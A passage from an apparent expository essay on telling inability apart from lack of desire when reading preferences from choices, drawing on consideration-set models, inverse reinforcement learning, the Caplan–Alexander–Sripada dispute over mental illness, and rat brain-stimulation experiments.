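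To separate the two explanations, the observer needs a change that he knows affects only one factor. Such a change is hard to find. Suppose he raises Ana's chance by offering free lessons to everyone, and the lessons also cut the cost of preparing from 2 to 1. Ben will now enter too, because 1.5 is more than 1, and the observer may wrongly conclude that Ben had doubted his ability. A bigger prize can also change beliefs, since Ana may suspect that an exam with such a generous prize is very hard.

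With a suitable change the observer can go further and recover the numbers. Suppose he can vary the cost and find the highest one at which each person still enters. For Ana it is 1 and for Ben it is 1.5. Each figure is only value times believed chance, so it doesn't separate them. He then adds a bonus worth 10 to each of them, payable only on passing, and finds the highest cost again. Ana's rises by 1, from 1 to 2, and Ben's rises by 10, from 1.5 to 11.5. In symbols, if $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the highest costs before and after a bonus of $b$, then

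$$\text{believed chance} = \frac{c_2-c_1}{b}, \qquad \text{value} = \frac{c_1}{\text{believed chance}}$$

This gives Ana a believed chance of 1/10 and a value of 10, and Ben a believed chance of 1 and a value of 1.5. The bonus works because its worth is known and each person gets it only if they succeed. A payment of 10 just for turning up would raise each person's highest cost by 10, whatever they thought of their chances.

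The calculation also assumes that the bonus means as much to Ana as to Ben, that it doesn't change what they believe, and that they multiply value by probability. Their decisions to stay at home can't confirm any of these assumptions.

### Fasting and starving

An observer can sometimes find out about ability directly. In Amartya Sen's *capability approach* to well-being, what a person is able to do and be matters as well as what she actually does. *entitlements and capabilities* (2021) gives the example of someone who is fasting and someone who is starving. Neither is adequately nourished, but an observer can tell them apart by asking whether each is *able* to be nourished, because only the person who is fasting could eat.

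Suppose a man hasn't eaten, and a visitor checks his larder to find out whether he could have. If it is full, and the man knows that and could safely eat, he is probably going hungry by choice. If it is empty, the visitor learns only that the man couldn't have eaten. He might be desperate for food, or he might have begun a hunger strike the day before the food ran out. Evidence that someone couldn't do something removes a reason to think he didn't care about it, but it isn't evidence that he did.

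Checking what is in a larder is also easier than checking what someone believes. Ana stays at home because she thinks she will fail, but she may play well enough to pass. If so, an examiner who tests her playing will find nothing wrong.

### Options that nobody noticed

People can also fail to choose something because they never noticed it. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, point out that a product may sell badly because customers don't like it or because they don't notice it. The manufacturer needs to know which, since improving the product won't help if customers don't notice it.

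Marketing researchers call the options that someone considers her *consideration set*. Without some assumption about what this set contains, an observer can't infer her preferences from her choices, because she may have overlooked everything she didn't choose. Masatlioglu and his co-authors make the modest assumption that removing an option she hadn't noticed doesn't change what she notices. If she chooses tea, but switches to something else when coffee is removed, she must have noticed the coffee. She chose tea anyway, so she prefers tea to coffee.

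This rule recovers some of the ranking but not always all of it. Adapting one of the paper's examples, suppose a guest chooses as follows:

| Drinks on the table | Choice |
|---|---|
| Tea, coffee, juice | Tea |
| Tea, coffee | Tea |
| Coffee, juice | Coffee |
| Tea, juice | Juice |

Perhaps juice is her favourite, followed by tea and then coffee, but she overlooks the juice whenever coffee is available. Or perhaps she likes tea best and juice least, and overlooks the tea only when juice is the only other drink. Both explanations fit every choice and the rule about noticing. In both, she prefers tea to coffee, but juice could be either her favourite or her least favourite.

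Someone may even prefer an option that she never picks when the alternative is there. Masatlioglu and colleagues imagine a shop with two aisles and a customer who visits only the first. With breakfast cereals in place of their unnamed products, the shop works like this:

- Each aisle has room for two products.
- Muesli and cornflakes come in such big boxes that they can't share an aisle.
- Cornflakes and porridge go in the first aisle whenever they are in stock.
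- Granola goes there only if there is still room after the staff have placed everything else.

A customer prefers muesli to cornflakes, but whenever the shop has cornflakes, the muesli is in an aisle she doesn't visit. If those are the only two products, she buys cornflakes. An observer would naturally but wrongly conclude that she prefers cornflakes.

He can correct the mistake by watching what she buys as cereals sell out. When all four are in stock, she buys porridge. When the cornflakes run out, the muesli moves to the first aisle and she buys that. Removing cornflakes changed her choice, so she must have noticed them and preferred porridge to cornflakes. When the porridge runs out too, the granola moves up and she buys that. Removing porridge also changed her choice, so by the same reasoning she preferred muesli to porridge. Therefore she prefers muesli to cornflakes.

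Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, apply a similar idea to choice frequencies. In their model each option has a fixed chance of catching someone's attention, and she picks the best of the options she notices. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in a working paper of the same title, give the formula. If $\gamma_a$ is the chance that she notices option $a$, she chooses it with probability

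$$P(a) = \gamma_a \prod_{b \text{ better than } a} (1-\gamma_b)$$

To choose $a$, a guest has to notice it and miss everything on the menu she likes more. Suppose she prefers tea to juice and juice to coffee, and notices the tea 40% of the time, the juice 50% of the time and the coffee 90% of the time.

| Drinks on the table | Tea | Juice | Coffee | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea and coffee | 40% | – | 54% | 6% |
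| Tea, juice and coffee | 40% | 30% | 27% | 3% |
| Tea only | 40% | – | – | 60% |
| Coffee only | – | – | 90% | 10% |

When offered tea and coffee, she takes coffee more often, though she likes tea more. When juice is offered too, she takes tea more often than coffee. An observer can still work out which she prefers by going back to the first two drinks and removing each in turn. Removing the coffee leaves tea at 40%, so coffee was never keeping her from tea. Removing the tea raises coffee from 54% to 90%, so she had sometimes taken tea when she would otherwise have taken coffee, which shows that she prefers tea.

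Manzini and Mariotti also show how to calculate the chance that she notices tea without knowing what she prefers. The observer needs three menus of two drinks and the share of mornings on which she took nothing from each. In this example she takes nothing from tea and coffee 6% of the time, from tea and juice 30%, and from coffee and juice 5%. So

$$\gamma_{\text{tea}} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.30}{0.05}} = 0.4$$

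The observer therefore has to vary the menu and record the mornings when she takes nothing. Boccardi proves a related result for people who differ in what they like and what they notice, again assuming that the choice sets vary fully and that there is a default option.

In this model, how often someone chooses a drink does not indicate how *much* they want it. The guest takes tea 40% of the time because that is how often she sees it, and she would do the same if she liked it twice as much. But under Luce's model, the same 40% would carry information about the size of her preference. Observers can test the two models against each other, because Luce's model predicts that removing the coffee will raise the share of tea.

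The weak point is the assumption that her chance of noticing a given drink is the same on every menu. Manzini and Mariotti cite a study of product brands that supports something close to this, but they also prove that if attention can vary freely with the menu, their model fits any choices. Attention may also depend on desire, since someone who badly wants tea is probably quicker to notice it.

### Any goal can fit any behaviour

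Computer scientists face a more general version of the problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where a program tries to infer the goals behind observed behaviour. This is useful when people can demonstrate a task to a robot, such as clearing a table, but can't state its goal precisely. The program represents a goal as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation.

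In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what such a program could learn about someone who makes mistakes. They call whatever turns a person's goals into behaviour her *planner*. It includes her reasoning, biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs, so Ana's gloomy view of her chances would be part of it. The observer in the paper already knows how the person would act in every possible situation and how the environment works, so he would know about the stiff coffee jar. He wants to split the behaviour into a goal and a planner.

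Their first theorem is that he can pair any goal whatever with any behaviour. The proof takes one line. Choose a goal, then let the planner be a rule that ignores the goal and produces the behaviour. A guest who always takes tea could have any of the following combinations of goal and planner:

| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | She takes tea regardless of what she wants |
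| To do whatever she in fact does | She picks the action she wants most |
| To avoid doing whatever she in fact does | She picks the action she wants least |

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out these silly ones. Scientists routinely use simplicity to choose between theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, a standard way to make Occam's razor precise.

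Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the guest's behaviour is 10,000 characters long. Any correct pair of goal and planner also reproduces the behaviour when the planner is run on the goal. If the code to run it takes 100 characters, a correct pair must be at least 9,900 characters long, because otherwise the pair and that code would make a shorter program. A silly pair needs only the 10,000 characters and an instruction to ignore the goal, which might take 50 more. So the sensible pair can be at most 150 characters shorter than a silly one, and it may well be longer.

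The guest would also behave the same in every situation if she wanted the exact opposite of what the most sensible account suggests and reversed every goal before acting on it. A program describing this reversed account needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish someone who loves coffee from someone who hates it and always acts against her own wishes.

Parts of this argument are less certain than the one-line theorem. An explanation's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann can exclude such languages only by calling them unreasonable. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, people will pay more for something after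 thinking of an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would need to include many such details. They support the conjecture with the fact that people disagree about what is rational. The reversal argument doesn't depend on this conjecture and is a serious problem by itself.

In practice, we often need to know people's goals to predict what they will do next, since nobody has a complete list of another person's actions. But correct predictions don't show that we have the goals right, because a silly explanation can make the same predictions as a sensible one. If "she loves coffee and dislikes asking for help" predicts next week's breakfasts, then so does "she wants nothing, and acts just as a coffee-lover who dislikes asking for help would act".

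Suppose a host wants to please his guest and must serve either tea or coffee, but knows nothing about which she wants. Whichever he picks, she may hate it and love the other, so he risks the largest possible loss. Tossing a coin halves his expected loss in the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, even in much more complicated situations, no strategy can guarantee to do better than half of the worst-case loss when nothing is known about the goal.

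In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, and opposite goals could lead her to the same action. She has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would give Bob a better hand, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and believe, based on his confidence, that he will beat her. An observer might learn which by finding out whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner. But a record of her actions doesn't include how she decides, and the observer would also have to interpret that information correctly.

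### What has to be assumed?

People constantly infer each other's goals, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people can do this because they share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that a program would need some of these assumptions too. They call them *normative assumptions* and hope that a few will be enough.

Researchers often assume that people make random errors and are more likely to choose better options, as in the logistic rule. But people also make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a man buys a chocolate bar at the station every evening and regrets it by the time he gets home. If all errors were random, thirty bars in thirty evenings would be strong evidence that he wants chocolate most.

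Owain Evans and his colleagues instead built particular biases into their model, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and estimated these together with the person's preferences. Suppose the man sometimes leaves by the far exit to avoid the shop. An observer who allows for temptation can explain both the detours and the chocolate by saying that the man wants to stop but sometimes gives in. But this assumes that giving in was the mistake. The observer could equally say that the man wants chocolate and takes the detours because of some strange fear of shops. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention an attempt to *learn* the planner, which first assumes that errors are random and then adjusts to systematic ones. They consider it promising, but it still has to start from the assumption that people are nearly rational.

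Economists who study choices over time face a version of this problem even when people make no mistakes. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain that choice frequencies can't determine both rewards and beliefs. For example, if someone moves between two situations and has two possible actions in each, her choice frequencies supply only two numbers, one for each situation. But there are nine unknowns: four rewards, four beliefs about where the actions lead, and the rate at which she discounts the future.

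An observer can always find some rewards that fit a person's choices. Rawat and Rust point out that setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it will reproduce her behaviour perfectly. This is close to saying that she wants to do whatever she does.

Choice data is much more useful when either people's beliefs or their rewards are already known. One study in the survey estimates what professional tennis players believe about their serves. The researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game, so they could use her choices of where to serve to estimate how likely she thought each kind of serve was to help. More often, economists assume that people know the true probabilities, then use their choices to estimate the rewards.

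That assumption would give the wrong value for Ana if she underestimated her playing. Suppose her real chance of passing is 90% and she values the certificate at 10. An economist who assumes she knows her chance will conclude that 0.9 times her value is no more than the cost of 2, so she values the certificate at no more than about 2.2. The model would fit her behaviour perfectly, but the economist would mistake her lack of confidence for a lack of interest.

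Observing people in more than one environment can also help. Suppose a woman climbs a hill every Saturday to a café at the top. She may go for the coffee or for the climb. Both explanations fit her behavior while the café is at the top, but they make different predictions if it moves to the bottom. Rawat and Rust report a proof from 2021 that two environments can be enough to determine someone's rewards, apart from a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in them. Observing experts who plan over different lengths of time can also reveal their rewards and how much they discount the future.

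These results assume that people pursue their rewards well, so they don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, in which the observer already knows what the person would do in every environment. Observing more tasks helps only if we also assume something about how she decides, for example that she wants the same things on both hills and responds sensibly when the café moves.

Some recent work aims to recover less than the exact reward. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) addresses cases where the data are consistent with several rewards, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) looks for a set of feasible rewards when nobody demonstrates the best behaviour. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that would make a player respond to others roughly as her true reward does. Even such a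 reward can be impossible to find if the observer sees only one fixed pair of strategies, and the method also assumes that some players are close to optimal.

Choice data is often useful even when it can't separate "can't" from "don't care". Rawat and Rust describe a route-planning system that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. It didn't have to establish whether drivers avoid a steep road because they dislike hills or because they doubt their cars can climb them. The reason would matter to someone deciding whether to flatten the road or tell drivers that their cars can climb it.

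The host can test whether the lid is stopping his guests by leaving the coffee jar open. If Anna starts taking coffee and Ruth doesn't, that is good evidence that the lid was stopping only Anna. This assumes that both guests notice the open jar, and that neither takes coffee just because he went to the trouble of opening it.

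## Does raising the stakes show whether someone could have acted otherwise?

The host could also find out about the lid without opening the jar himself, by offering Anna £1,000 to have a cup of coffee. If she then gets the lid off, it seems that she could have done so all along. In an *incentive test* like this one, an observer raises a reward or a penalty and takes any change in behaviour as evidence that the person could have acted differently before.

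In *The Economics of Szasz*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2006) applied an extreme version of this test to mental illness, replacing the £1,000 with a gun. This started a dispute that was still going in 2023. The dispute bears on whether we can judge how much people want something by how often they choose it. Suppose a man drinks heavily every day but would stop if threatened. If Caplan is right, the man prefers drinking to everything he gives up for it, so how often he drinks is a fair guide to what he wants. If the critics are right, he may drink every day even though he cares more about his family.

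### Preferences, constraints and a gun

Caplan started from the ideas of Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who argued for more than forty years that mental illness is a "myth". Szasz accepted that people behave oddly and have trouble coping with life, but thought a psychiatric diagnosis expresses a moral judgement about their behaviour. He drew an analogy with someone who is unhappy with television, who may have a broken set or may dislike the programme. Only the broken set is like an illness.

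Caplan restates this in terms of consumer theory, which explains what people buy by their *constraints* (what they can afford) and their *preferences*. Flu tightens a person's constraints, because for any given amount of rest in a day, she can't walk as far as when she is well. Heavy drinking doesn't seem to work like that, and Caplan treats it as an unusually strong preference for alcohol. He treats attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) as a strong dislike of work combined with a taste for variety, and points out that nobody accuses a boy with ADHD of forgetting to play video games. He doesn't claim that this covers every condition. Genuine hallucinations are probably constraints, since people can't stop them just by wanting to.

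For doubtful cases, Caplan proposes the *gun-to-the-head test*. If a change in incentives changes what someone does, she could have acted that way all along but preferred not to. A paralysed man won't walk at gunpoint, but an alcoholic will probably put down his glass. If the threat fails, Caplan thinks it very likely that the person can't comply, but she may be someone who would rather die than change.

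People rarely face an actual gun, so his evidence comes from milder incentives:

- Users of hard drugs buy less when the price goes up.
- Many heavy users of alcohol and drugs stop altogether for a moderate payment.
- Some psychiatric hospitals pay patients in tokens, which they can exchange for snacks, magazines or permission to walk in the grounds. The patients wash more, join in more and threaten people less, and they talk less about their delusions.
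- Patients hide their symptoms to avoid unpleasant treatments or to get out of hospital.

The evidence from prices is weaker than it looks. Suppose a man spends all of his spare £40 a week on a drug that costs £10 a dose. If the price rises to £20, he will buy two doses instead of four, even if he would do anything for more, because he has run out of money. In Caplan's own terms, his constraints have changed. Payments for staying sober don't have this problem, since they leave the man free to go on buying as much as before. (How well such payments work in experiments is a separate question.)

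Delusions are also a difficult case, because an incentive may change what people say without changing what they believe. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015), writes that he sincerely believes Greenland is in the northern hemisphere, but would say it was wherever his doctors liked if they threatened him with electric shocks. Caplan had anticipated this objection in discussing the mathematician John Nash, who believed for years that he was a godlike figure but acted more normally to stay out of hospital. Caplan argues that if Nash had been unable to believe anything else, he would have expected to free himself whenever he liked. Nash's efforts to stay out of hospital show he knew that others controlled his release, but people often hold inconsistent beliefs, so this doesn't show that he could have given up the delusion.

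Alexander therefore looked for a symptom that patients can't hide. Some people with schizophrenia have a *thought disorder*, in which their sentences drift off topic or follow the sounds of words instead of their meaning. He has told such patients that he is more likely to discharge them if they can produce a coherent sentence, and as far as he can tell, they can't. Although these were informal trials on his own patients, they suggest that some mental illness is a constraint by Caplan's test.

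In a post on the economics site Econlib (2018), Caplan suggests that if people can stop drinking, they say they can't partly out of politeness. He compares it to "I can't come to your party", which usually means that the speaker would rather do something else. He is right that people use "can't" loosely, but people who really can't come to the party say the same thing, so an observer needs further evidence to tell which is meant.

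### A cough at gunpoint

Alexander compares two people who have both been calling in sick and lying in bed. Alice has diagnoses of ADHD and depression. Bob, an executive who normally works 14 hours a day and trains for a marathon, has the flu. Both wish they could work hard and stay active. On Caplan's account, Alice has unusual preferences and Bob has a constraint, but an observer who recorded only their behaviour this week couldn't tell who had which.

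In *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, Caplan answers that physical illness often reduces both what people can do and what they want to do. When he has the flu, he can't lift as much weight as usual, and he doesn't feel like lifting anyway. Someone who is sick of her job has lost only the desire to work.

That answer is reasonable within its limits, but it requires accepting that much of what a person with the flu does or doesn't do reflects changed preferences. Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, responds that nobody with the flu minds about the weights. They mind feeling too ill to get up, and many of them would get up with a gun to their heads.

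He adds several cases in which the test gives a strange result. A respiratory infection makes people cough, but he thinks he could hold back a cough if his life depended on it. Shingles sometimes causes a violent itch with no visible rash. He once had this and scratched himself constantly, though at gunpoint he would have sat on his hands. By Caplan's test, the infections have given him a preference for coughing and a preference for scratching. (Caplan's paper had listed not sneezing as something that a cold puts out of reach.)

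This may be true in a narrow sense, since someone who scratches an itch does want to scratch it. But how often he scratches is a very poor guide to what he cares about. He would pay to be rid of the itch, and once it was gone he wouldn't miss the scratching. Alexander calls preferences like this, which the person would rather not have, *urges*, and contrasts them with *goals*, which the person is happy to have. He admits the line isn't sharp.

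He then assigns them illustrative numbers. Alice has looked forward to her child's wedding for years, and her desire to attend has a strength of 100. Just before it starts, she gets a migraine, and her urge to stay in a dark room has a strength of 200, so she misses the wedding. If someone had threatened to shoot her unless she went, she would have gone, because her fear of death has a strength of 9,999.

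This model doesn't contradict the law of desire, because Alice always acts on the larger number. Caplan could accept every step of it and say that she preferred the dark room. Alexander disputes what we can conclude from that preference. Her staying at home doesn't show that the wedding mattered little to her, and the threat succeeds only by adding a reason that was absent before.

His longer example follows a man who wants to stay sober for his family but has a strong urge to drink:

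| What has happened so far | For sobriety | For drinking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 200 | He drinks |
| He takes a drug that weakens the urge and joins Alcoholics Anonymous | 120 | 180 | He drinks |
| He also sees a therapist, reads a book on self-control, hears that he may lose his job, and pledges $20,000 that he forfeits if he drinks | 190 | 180 | He stays sober |
| A friend dies, and he stops going to meetings | 170 | 200 | He drinks |

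The pledge adds 20. Without it, the third row would be 170 against 180, and he would still be drinking. At the start, the same pledge would have brought him only to 120 against 200. An observer who saw him stop on the day he made the pledge might wrongly conclude that $20,000 had been enough all along. Whether an incentive works depends on everything else influencing him that day.

In a later post, *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander argues that there is no sharp line between preferences and constraints. He imagines that he has run 5 km, as far as he normally gets, when a demon threatens to kill him unless he runs another kilometer. He does, and when the demon threatens him again, he runs a seventh in great pain. With his family's lives and a million dollars at stake, he reaches 7.1 km and then collapses. It would be odd to say that he merely preferred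 not to run 7.1 km but was unable to run 7.2.

Caplan insists that the two categories cover everything, since a person who does something either wanted to or had to. The runner's case doesn't completely refute that, because a blurred boundary can still have clear cases on each side, and this man plainly could have run 6 km. But it does show that whether he could have gone further depends on how much pain and effort are allowed. If the test is a threat of death, nearly any amount is allowed. When people ask whether a colleague could have come to work, they usually have a lower limit in mind.

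Alexander also describes threats that don't work. A psychotic man attacks the police, they warn him that they will shoot, and he keeps coming because he believes he is invincible. Caplan could say that the man preferred attacking to living, since his caution about failed threats allows this. But if he says this whenever a threat fails, both successful and failed threats will count as showing a preference, and the test can't distinguish a preference from anything else.

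### Resisting one urge and resisting thousands

The philosopher Chandra Sripada (2022), in *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences*, goes further than Alexander, because he rejects the law of desire. His argument runs as follows:

1. If people who act intentionally always do what they are most strongly motivated to do, then what they do reveals their strongest motive. Sripada calls this the *law of revealed desire*.
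2. Caplan's account depends on it. If a woman intentionally washes her hands for the thirteenth time in a row, though her skin is cracked and painful, the law implies that washing is what she most wanted.
3. But people don't only have desires. They also have spontaneous *pulses*, such as habits, cravings and distractions, which lead to action by default unless something stops them.
4. People can stop a pulse by regulating it, for example by turning their attention elsewhere, but their capacity to do this is limited.
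5. So a person can most want one thing, have a pulse towards another, fail to regulate it, and act on the pulse. What she does then doesn't reveal what she most wants.
6. In many mental disorders, abnormal pulses arrive in huge numbers for months or years. Regulation will predictably fail some of the time, even if the person could resist any one of them.

Laboratory tasks support the middle of this argument. In the Stroop task, people see the word "red" in blue ink and must name the ink color, which requires holding back a strong tendency to read the word. In another task, people press a button for every letter except X. About nine letters in ten aren't X, so they get into the habit of pressing, and pressing at an X doesn't show that they like pressing at X's. When smokers and dieters try to reduce a craving while looking at tempting pictures, brain scans typically show more activity in regions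 linked with control and less in regions linked with reward.

These tasks don't last for months, though, so they are good evidence that people regulate pulses but much weaker evidence about how regulation wears down over a year. Sripada relies mainly on descriptions of particular disorders to support the claim about wearing down.

**Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD).** A person with OCD may think her hands are contaminated and feel an urge to wash them dozens or hundreds of times a day. Sripada thinks she can resist each urge fairly easily, but that resisting them all is too great a burden. The effort is unpleasant, and it uses the same limited mental resources as planning and solving problems, so she can't do much else in the meantime. If she has 100 urges a day and each takes three minutes to resist, resisting them all takes five hours. If she resists one urge because someone is holding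 a gun to her head, that shows only that she can resist for three minutes.

**ADHD.** Here the problem is error and not exhaustion. A whisper in the corridor or a thought about lunch draws everyone's attention now and then, and usually it takes little effort to return to the task. Sripada suggests that people with ADHD either have more of these distractions or fail to resist them slightly more often. Small differences add up. If someone meets 100 distractions a day and has the same chance of resisting each, whatever happened with the others, the figures are:

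| Chance of resisting each distraction | Average lapses a day | Days with no lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |

A woman who succeeds in 99% of about 100 attempts a day still lapses about once a day. Her chance of getting through 30 days without a lapse is roughly one in 12 trillion. If each lapse means a missed appointment or a mistake in her accounts, she will soon be in trouble at work.

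The table also shows that the same behaviour can give very different choice frequencies, depending on what the observer counts as an occasion. If he counts each distraction, she chooses her work 99% of the time and seems to prefer it strongly. If he counts days, she stays on task for the whole day only 37% of the time, and he might conclude that she likes being distracted.

He learns almost nothing by threatening her over one distraction, because she would probably have resisted that one anyway. He could instead keep the gun there all year. Suppose the threat raises her chance of resisting each distraction to 99.99%. With 100 distractions a day, she will get through 99% of days without a lapse, but she still has a 97% chance of at least one lapse during the year. Nobody has run this experiment, and a permanent threat might sharpen her attention more than that or exhaust her sooner. But the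 calculation shows how a person could comply with every threat that lasts a minute and still fail to comply with one that lasts a year.

Overeating is similar. A post on Econlib sums up Caplan's test by saying that a gun can't make a diabetic normalise his insulin, but can make someone with an eating disorder put down a doughnut. But putting down one doughnut is different from keeping to a diet for months.

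Sripada's case against reading people's priorities off their behaviour is stronger than his case against the law of desire. The law covers only intentional action, and people don't usually drift off in a lecture on purpose, so a defender of the law can set many lapses of attention aside. That doesn't help Caplan, because an unintentional lapse doesn't reveal a preference either. Washing one's hands is intentional, but the defender can say that by the eightieth urge the woman wants relief more than anything else. Sripada admits that it is hard to say what someone "most wants" when goals and pulses are separate sources of motivation, and he doesn't try to settle it.

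### Why seek treatment for something you prefer?

Sripada also has an argument that doesn't depend on how regulation works. Many people with OCD, ADHD or depression go to clinics month after month and put up with demanding treatments. If a woman with ADHD prefers variety and distraction to being organised, it is hard to see why she would go. According to Alexander, about 95% of people who see a psychiatrist outside hospital do so by choice.

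Caplan suggests in a 2006 paper that heavy drinkers express regret because it protects them from blame and punishment. No doubt some do, but Alexander describes a typical alcoholic who goes to meetings three times a week for three years, gets drunk after one terrible day, and is so ashamed that he attempts suicide. Most people would not go that far just to have an excuse.

Perhaps the woman likes distraction but goes to the clinic because other people object to the consequences. Sripada replies that we should include the consequences in the options. She can have both distraction and trouble with other people, or neither. If she prefers neither, then on Caplan's view she will simply stop being distracted. If she prefers distraction even with the trouble, Caplan's view still doesn't explain why she wants treatment.

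This leaves out the effort of staying organised. Suppose being organised is worth 10 to her, avoiding the effort it takes is worth 12, and being distracted is worth 0. Without treatment, trying to be organised would leave her 2 worse off, so she doesn't try. Treatment costs 3 and reduces the effort to 5, which leaves her 2 better off. She will pay for the treatment, but she was also doing what she preferred before she had it, just as someone who leaves the washing-up may buy a dishwasher. So seeking treatment doesn't show that people have been acting against their preferences. But this defence of Caplan counts against the tally, because before treatment she was organised on no days even though being organised was worth 10 to her.

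Caplan's reply, in a post on Econlib, is about *meta-preferences*, the preferences people have about their own preferences. His example is a gene that makes people dislike coriander. Nobody chooses the gene, but people who have it can eat coriander and strongly prefer not to. In the same way, he says, alcoholics value drink above family harmony but don't like that they do, and many would press a button that ended their craving. He also bets that most gay teenagers would take a pill that permanently ended their same-sex attraction, and asks Alexander whether that shows that they are ill. It doesn't, which is a good objection to defining illness as having a preference one wishes to lose, but the objection doesn't show whether an alcoholic can stop drinking.

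Sripada answers with a dilemma about a depressed man who prefers to lie in bed but has a meta-preference not to be like that. Which of the two preferences is stronger?

- If it is the preference for lying in bed, why does he keep going to a clinic to get rid of it?
- If it is the meta-preference, then lying in bed isn't what he most prefers, as Caplan had claimed. And if what he most prefers still doesn't happen, some constraint is probably preventing it.

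The first half of the dilemma assumes that one of the two is always stronger. Kling, in *Scott Alexander on human decision-making*, describes a man who wakes up hungover and resolves never to get drunk again, but later, among drinkers, wants another drink more than he wants to keep his resolution. He may be doing what he most wants at each moment, so he could book an appointment in the morning and drink in the evening without breaking the law of desire.

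But Caplan can't easily use this escape. In 2006 he wrote that models with changing or multiple selves don't fit most serious mental illness, because the people concerned keep behaving the same way and show no sign of wanting to change. In his later reply he adds that if such models mattered much in practice, stickK.com, a website where people commit themselves to their goals, would be a technology giant. The changing-selves account does fit quite well when someone wants to change, though, and the observer then has a further difficulty, because the man's drinking shows only what he wanted in the evenings and not what he wanted in the mornings.

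### What the host would learn from £1,000

Suppose coffee is worth 6 to Anna, but the pain of forcing the jar open is worth −9. Ruth can open the jar easily, but drinking coffee is worth −3 to her. Neither drinks any. Each would drink a cup for a reward worth more than 3, so a host who found that exact threshold still couldn't tell which guest likes coffee. He would learn only the value of the coffee minus the pain of getting it. He couldn't learn even that from Caplan's test, because a threat at gunpoint outweighs almost any threshold.

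If Anna forces the lid for £1,000, the host knows that she was able to do it that morning, provided the money didn't change anything else. He doesn't know whether she could do it every morning, because her fingers might be so sore afterwards that she couldn't open the jar again that week for any sum.

If she doesn't open it even for £1,000, he still can't conclude that she doesn't want coffee or the money. Caplan's paralysed man stays in his chair even with a gun to his head, though he probably wants very much to stand up.

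## Which experiments separate ability from motivation?

The host learns little about Anna by offering her £1,000, because he sees how she responds to only one reward. Experimenters who want to separate ability from motivation take many smaller measurements. They vary the reward and the difficulty of getting it, one at a time where they can, and look for a pattern that only one of the explanations predicts.

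### Moving the curve

Rats will press a lever repeatedly for a brief burst of electrical stimulation to certain parts of the brain. The reward is convenient because an experimenter can set its strength precisely and the rat never gets full. If a rat presses less after a drug injection, the drug may have made the stimulation less rewarding or made the rat too clumsy to press quickly.

To find out which, the experimenter can measure how fast the rat presses at many strengths of stimulation and draw a curve. Edmonds and Gallistel (1974) and Miliaressis and colleagues (1986) worked on this method. The idea is that a harder task and a weaker reward should move the curve in different directions, as they do for this imaginary rat:

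| Pulses per second in each burst | Presses per minute, normally | With a stiff lever | With a weaker reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 60 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| 80 | 78 | 39 | 60 |
| 100 | 80 | 40 | 78 |
| 120 | 80 | 40 | 80 |

An observer who measured only at 60 pulses a second would see a large drop in pressing either way and couldn't tell the causes apart. Stronger stimulation makes up for the weaker reward, so the rat presses as fast as ever at 120 pulses, and the whole curve has moved to the right. It doesn't help with the stiff lever, where the top of the curve has fallen by half.

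This assumes that a stiff lever affects only how fast the rat can press, but it also makes pressing more tiring, and the rat could groom or explore instead. A burst that was just worth the effort before may no longer be, so the rat will press only for stronger ones. The curve then moves to the right, just as it would if the reward had weakened.

### Adding a price

Peter Shizgal's group dealt with part of this problem by also varying how long a rat has to work to earn each burst of stimulation. Hernandez, Breton and colleagues (2010), in *At What Stage of Neural Processing Does Cocaine Act to Boost Pursuit of Rewards?*, used this method to find out why cocaine makes rats work harder for stimulation. Their rats had to hold a lever down for a set number of seconds, which the paper calls the *price*. The experimenters recorded the share of the available time that each rat spent holding the lever.

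In a simplified version of their model, this share depends on

$$\text{payoff} = \frac{\text{intensity of the reward}}{\text{effort} \times \text{price}}$$

compared with the payoff from everything else the rat could do in the cage. The intensity grows with the number of pulses per second but eventually levels off, after which extra pulses add nothing.

Suppose a rat spends half its time on the lever when the payoff is 1, and that holding the lever has an effort of 1. The intensity is 2 at 25 pulses a second and 5 at 50, and it never exceeds 10. Three drugs could then have these effects:

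| | Pulses per second needed for half the rat's time, at a price of 5 seconds | Highest price at which it gives half its time to the strongest stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 50 | 10 seconds |
| Each pulse counts double | 25 | 10 seconds |
| Every reward is 2.5 times as intense | 25 | 25 seconds |
| Holding the lever takes 2.5 times less effort | 25 | 25 seconds |

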